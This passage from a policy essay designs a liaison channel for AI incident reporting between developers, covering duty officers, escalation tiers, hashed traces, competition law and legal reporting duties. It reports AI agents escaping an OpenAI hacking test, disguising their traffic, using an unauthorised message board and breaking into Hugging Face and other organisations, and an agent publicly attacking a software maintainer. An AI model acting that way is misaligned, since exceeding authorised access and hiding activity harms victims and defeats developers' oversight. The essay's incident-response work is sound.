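A channel limited to frontier developers would leave out many of the organisations that cause, carry or suffer an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may have no logs of what it did. A cloud company or a platform that distributes models is more likely to notice a problem.

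SAFE's draft allows suitably broad participation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that it invites developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". More than 120 organisations belonged to the alliance by August, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Members could therefore report an intrusion to the exchange without reaching the two companies whose agents had caused the best-known intrusions.

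A liaison channel could have two kinds of participant, members and guests. Members would sign an agreement with the host, pay a fee that rises with their size and accept deadlines for answering. Guests would sign nothing, but would give the host a telephone number, answer test calls and receive only messages that concern them. A developer in Beijing could then be reached without joining an organisation full of American rivals, and could name a law firm or university as its contact if it did not want to give a direct number. By answering, it would show that it accepts the channel, as North Korea does at Panmunjom.

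Guests would promise no confidentiality, so the host should send them only what the sender would be willing to tell a stranger. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. An American company that sent a Chinese rival a working attack method would have to assume that the Chinese government might see it. Sharing a list of times and stolen accounts would be much less dangerous.

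Guests are useful but unreliable, because they can stop answering at any time. If members pay and guests don't, members also have a reason to leave. The host could offset this by sending members warnings about shared weaknesses as well as messages about themselves.

### Duty officers

Each member would name a duty officer and a deputy for every hour of the week. Both would need to understand security logs and know whom to call. Most importantly, they would have the power to pause a test inside their own company. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours to do this.

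A rival could abuse this power by raising a false alarm just before a product launch. The officer should therefore wait until a search of the company's own logs finds a match, and then pause only the work linked to it. Some pauses will still be unnecessary. That is acceptable for an internal hacking test, but pausing a service with millions of customers would need a senior manager's decision.

### Deciding when to call

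*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of whether rules for escalating AI incidents catch the incidents they are meant to catch. For this test, the researchers drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether a legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the developer's loss of control over a model. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same cause, rates the harm, and asks whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. A final criterion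 covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by hackers linked to China who used an Anthropic model; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; websites that planted propaganda in chatbots' training data |
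| Alert others | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Take no action | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; a developer's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. Deepfakes and psychological harm were harder because individual cases looked minor but were severe in total. The test is small, and its authors acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, which matter a great deal to someone on night duty.

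Most of the five escalated incidents would not suit a liaison line. A call does little, for example, about psychological harm that builds up over months across several companies' products. The incident in which an agent attacked the maintainer suits it better, even though it rated only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so a host could have asked developers whether they recognised it.

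The following levels adapt the criteria to a line between companies.

| Level | What triggers it | Acknowledge within | Give a first answer within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An AI system may still be inside another organisation's systems; theft of model weights; loss of control; help with a weapon that could kill many people | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Serious | An intrusion that has ended; a weakness that other developers probably share | 2 hours | 24 hours |
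| Routine | Near misses; notice of a test that others could mistake for an attack | 1 working day | 5 working days |

Two near misses with the same cause within 60 days should count as serious. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping near misses this way, with time windows that vary by type of cause. The 60-day window is based on OpenAI's experience. Its staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board around 26 May and again on 27 June, and with a 30-day window, the two sightings would probably have counted as unrelated.

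Callers do not need to establish whether the harm was deliberate before they call. Gomez and colleagues leave out intent because responders can rarely determine it at the start. SAFE's draft follows the same approach and adds that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not remove the duty to report.

Broad triggers for urgent queries would take up a lot of skilled engineers' time. If thirty companies each put two engineers on a two-hour search, one query takes 120 engineer-hours. One false alarm a week would occupy the equivalent of three or four engineers all year, and the people answering would soon take the queries less seriously. The host should therefore ask for at least one usable technical trace before it sends a query to everyone.

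### The first message

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a standard set of facts for AI incident reports. These include the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Hardly anyone knows all of this in the first hour after an incident. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that forms should allow as much information as possible but require as little as possible, so that companies worry less about leaks.

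| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Time of the activity, in UTC, and whether it is continuing | Required |
| Sender and a number for calling back | Required, but for the host only |
| At least one trace, such as a server name, an account or a stolen credential | Required |
| What the sender wants the recipient to do | Required |
| Model, type of test, harm and people affected | Optional |
| Motive and suspected culprit | Left out |

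A message full of working passwords would be worth stealing, so the sender can run each password through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and send only the codes. The same password always gives the same code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to a long random password. If two companies send the host matching codes, both have seen the same password.

The method is weaker for server names because people can guess them. Anyone who had another company's codes could hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Each company should therefore send its codes only to the host, which would report only matches. The companies would then have to trust the host not to guess names in the same way.

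Better labels on agents would make much of this searching unnecessary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it. But the agents in July disguised much of their traffic, so a label that an agent can remove would not be enough.

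### What the host passes on

The host would follow several rules from the start, so that it never has to choose between two paying members during a crisis.

- If the sender does not know whose system is involved, the host sends the query to all participants without naming the sender.
- If a member finds a match, the host connects the two companies. A guest may decline, and the host then tells the sender only that the question is still open.
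- If other developers probably share the weakness, the host sends them a technical warning within 24 hours, without names.
- The host gives nothing to governments or the press unless the sender agrees or the law compels it.

Competitors will still learn something. Only a few companies run large hacking tests with AI agents, so an anonymous warning about one may reveal who sent it. Requiring recipients to delete data would limit the damage. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding deal to test each other's commercial models, with a similar term that neither would keep the other's data. On the liaison line, recipients would delete traces of a query after 30 days if they found no match. They would then miss any match that surfaced later, unless the host sent the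 query again.

The host also has to avoid giving false reassurance. Suppose a victim thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the participating developers is responsible, and a responsible developer's search finds the evidence 70 percent of the time. If every developer answers that it found nothing, the chance that one of them is responsible is still 0.24/0.44, or about 55 percent. The host must therefore never present "no match" as proof that a developer was not responsible. Each answer should say which logs the developer searched and for which dates, although this reveals a little about its systems and takes longer than a plain no.

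### Records, test calls and exercises

The host would record the text of each message, when it arrived and who acknowledged it. The recipient would read back names, times and numbers before acting. This takes a minute or two and would catch an error like Moscow's confusion over the name of the *Liberty*.

The detailed evidence should stay with the companies. Under SAFE's draft, members would preserve an agent's prompts, tool use, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that surrounds and watches an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. If the host also held copies of all these records, it would be an obvious target for thieves and lawsuits. It can instead keep a hash of each important file, which lets an investigator check later that nobody has altered the original but can't recover a file that a company has lost.

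The host would call every duty officer once a week at an unannounced hour. With thirty companies and ten minutes per call, that comes to 260 hours a year. In a few of the calls, the host should ask the officer to find a harmless trace that the company's own security managers have planted in its logs, because an officer who answers promptly may still be unable to find anything. If an officer missed a call, the host would try another contact the same day, so that silence during an emergency is less likely to be caused by an outdated telephone number.

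The yearly exercise should not simply repeat the last famous incident. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn governments about this bias. Of 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism. The paper instead chooses three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and writes a scenario for each of the eight combinations. It does this for four classes of threat. The two most relevant to developers, loss of control and cyberattacks, give 16 scenarios, which the exercise could cover in four years by using four each year. Exercises take senior people away from other work for a day. They also show rivals how a company responds under pressure, so the host may have to run some parts separately.

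### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

The replay below starts on Monday 13 July 2026, the later of the two possible dates on which Hugging Face detected the attack. It assumes both companies take part in the channel. Public accounts do not give the hour of detection, so the clock times are assumptions.

| Time (UTC) | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, 09:00 | Hugging Face recognises an attack and cuts off the intruder | Recorded event; assumed hour |
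| 10:00 | Its duty officer calls the host and reports an urgent incident by an unknown automated intruder | Assumed |
| 10:10 | The host reads the message back and asks for technical traces | Procedure |
| 14:00 | Hugging Face finds a server name and a storage account in the agents' own logs | Recorded finding; assumed time |
| 14:15 | The host sends the query to all developers and cloud companies on the line | Procedure |
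| 14:30 | OpenAI's duty officer acknowledges it | Procedure |
| 16:15 | OpenAI finds its own server name and reports a match | Assumed |
| 16:30 | The host connects the two companies, and OpenAI's officer orders the linked tests to stop | Procedure |
| 18:00 | OpenAI lists the Hugging Face credentials in the storage account, and Hugging Face replaces any that still work | Assumed |
| 14 July, 16:00 | The host warns other developers that agents have escaped from a hacking test, without naming OpenAI | Procedure |

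In the replay, the two companies make contact about a week earlier than they did in reality, probably early enough to prevent the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The companies whose accounts the agents had used could also have found out sooner.

Warning other developers might have mattered just as much. After learning what OpenAI's models had done, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. A warning on 14 July could have started that review a week before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility.

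How much time the channel saves depends heavily on when Hugging Face finds the server name. If it finds the name only on 16 July, the day it announced the attack, the channel saves about four days. If OpenAI searches the wrong logs, the channel may save no time, and a mistaken "no match" could lead Hugging Face's investigators to look elsewhere. The channel doesn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face in any version of this scenario. A near-miss report in May or June might have led an outsider to ask why OpenAI's tests were still running, but only if OpenAI had thought the events worth reporting.

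### Competition law

Competition law lets rivals talk but forbids agreements that restrict competition. Exchanges about prices, customers or release dates can be evidence of such an agreement. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of stolen credentials is a clear example of such information.

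Companies disagree about how much more legal protection they need. The Frontier Model Forum's director has asked Congress for clearer guidance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

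The main existing American protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share cyber-threat indicators in the way the law prescribes. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and then revived it with short extensions, so a host cannot count on it lasting. It also covers AI incidents only partly, because a report that a model deceived its developer may not count as a threat indicator the way an attacking server's address does. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable, again relaying Bloomberg, reports that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

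Some people fear that the channel could become cover for collusion, and an exemption would not address that fear. A few dominant companies could use a private line to agree to delay a product or shut out a newcomer. The fear is more plausible now that the heads of several developers publicly favour slowing AI development. An agreement about how fast rivals train or release models carries far more legal risk than an incident notice, so any talks about pace need to be held separately from the channel and involve different people.

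Duty officers should use the fixed form and have no role in sales or product planning. An outside competition lawyer could read a sample of the messages every quarter. That review would give one more person access to companies' secrets, and the fixed form may leave out an unusual detail that would have solved the case. Lawyers should approve the form and the rules once and check messages later, because approving each message beforehand would make the channel too slow to serve its purpose.

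### What a company admits

A company that says its agents broke into somebody's computers has supplied evidence for a lawsuit, and SAFE's draft doesn't formally protect companies that volunteer such information. Its supporters are counting on the habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity to carry over, but that information is usually about somebody else's attack, and here companies would be reporting attacks by their own agents. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", though the people he had heard from were probably the most enthusiastic.

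The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report to NASA, but a private host can't do the same for developers. GovAI recommends that lawmakers test safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Until they do, members could agree by contract not to use a first message as evidence against its sender. A member that was attacked could still sue on the basis of its own logs. It would give up some convenient evidence in exchange for an earlier warning, a trade that seems good during an attack but may seem worse a year later. The contract would not bind customers, shareholders or prosecutors.

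### Reports that the law requires

A message through the channel does not count as a report to the authorities. Three sets of rules matter most to the large developers.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
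| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

These rules don't cover many of the events that a liaison channel should handle. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the EU definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Gomez and colleagues criticise both the EU and California rules for usually applying only after harm has occurred. A developer may find out that somebody has stolen its model but never learn what the thief does with it.

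The Hugging Face attack fell into this gap. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI wants lawmakers to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to require independent investigations of the most serious incidents.

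The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and advises against designing information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The concern is understandable, because a message on the line may prove when a company learned of an incident and so start a reporting deadline. But a company that keeps its messages vague to avoid the deadline makes them less useful to the victim. If the facts are serious enough to start the deadline, the company should report them. The form could include a box where the company indicates whether its lawyers have checked its reporting duties, and the host could ask again the next day.

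The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The channel can avoid this problem if only facts are due in the first hours. SAFE similarly separates early reports from later ones. It asks members to notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers would hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.

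Critics could object that a private channel lets companies settle matters before the public hears of them. The rules should therefore leave the victim free to publish what it learned from its own systems at any time, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. The host should also publish yearly figures for incidents, response times and unanswered queries. Both rules make some developers less willing to speak, since the other company may go public before they have finished investigating. Lehane has said that voluntary industry standards should complement mandatory safeguards and democratic oversight, not replace them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. If a legislature dropped reporting laws because the channel existed, it would lose the only information that developers cannot choose to withhold.

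### When a developer would rather stay silent

A developer has the most to gain from staying silent when the victim hasn't noticed anything. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see the early signs of danger and have the least institutional incentive to report them.

Suppose, for illustration, that telling the victim does a developer 4 units of harm, in legal fees and embarrassment, and that staying silent does it 10 units of harm if somebody finds out. The developer does better to speak only if the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. At 25 percent, silence does 2.5 units of harm on average, so the developer says nothing. A contract or a safe harbour that reduced the harm from telling to 2 units would change its decision.

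The channel can also raise the chance of discovery. Once a victim can ask every developer about a server name in one afternoon, an intruding agent is easier to trace, and a developer that knows this has more reason to call before the victim asks. If the chance of discovery rises from 25 to 50 percent, the developer expects to lose less by speaking than by staying silent, even without legal protection. The channel doesn't have this effect when the victim never notices the intrusion.

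A developer might respond by keeping fewer logs, because it can't match a trace it has deleted. SAFE's draft would have members preserve evidence from incidents, and GovAI wants the law to specify what frontier developers must keep. Storage costs money, and old logs contain customers' data and working passwords that somebody could steal. Deleting logs after a fixed period, perhaps six months, would limit that risk, but it would have erased the April records of an intrusion that a victim noticed only in November.
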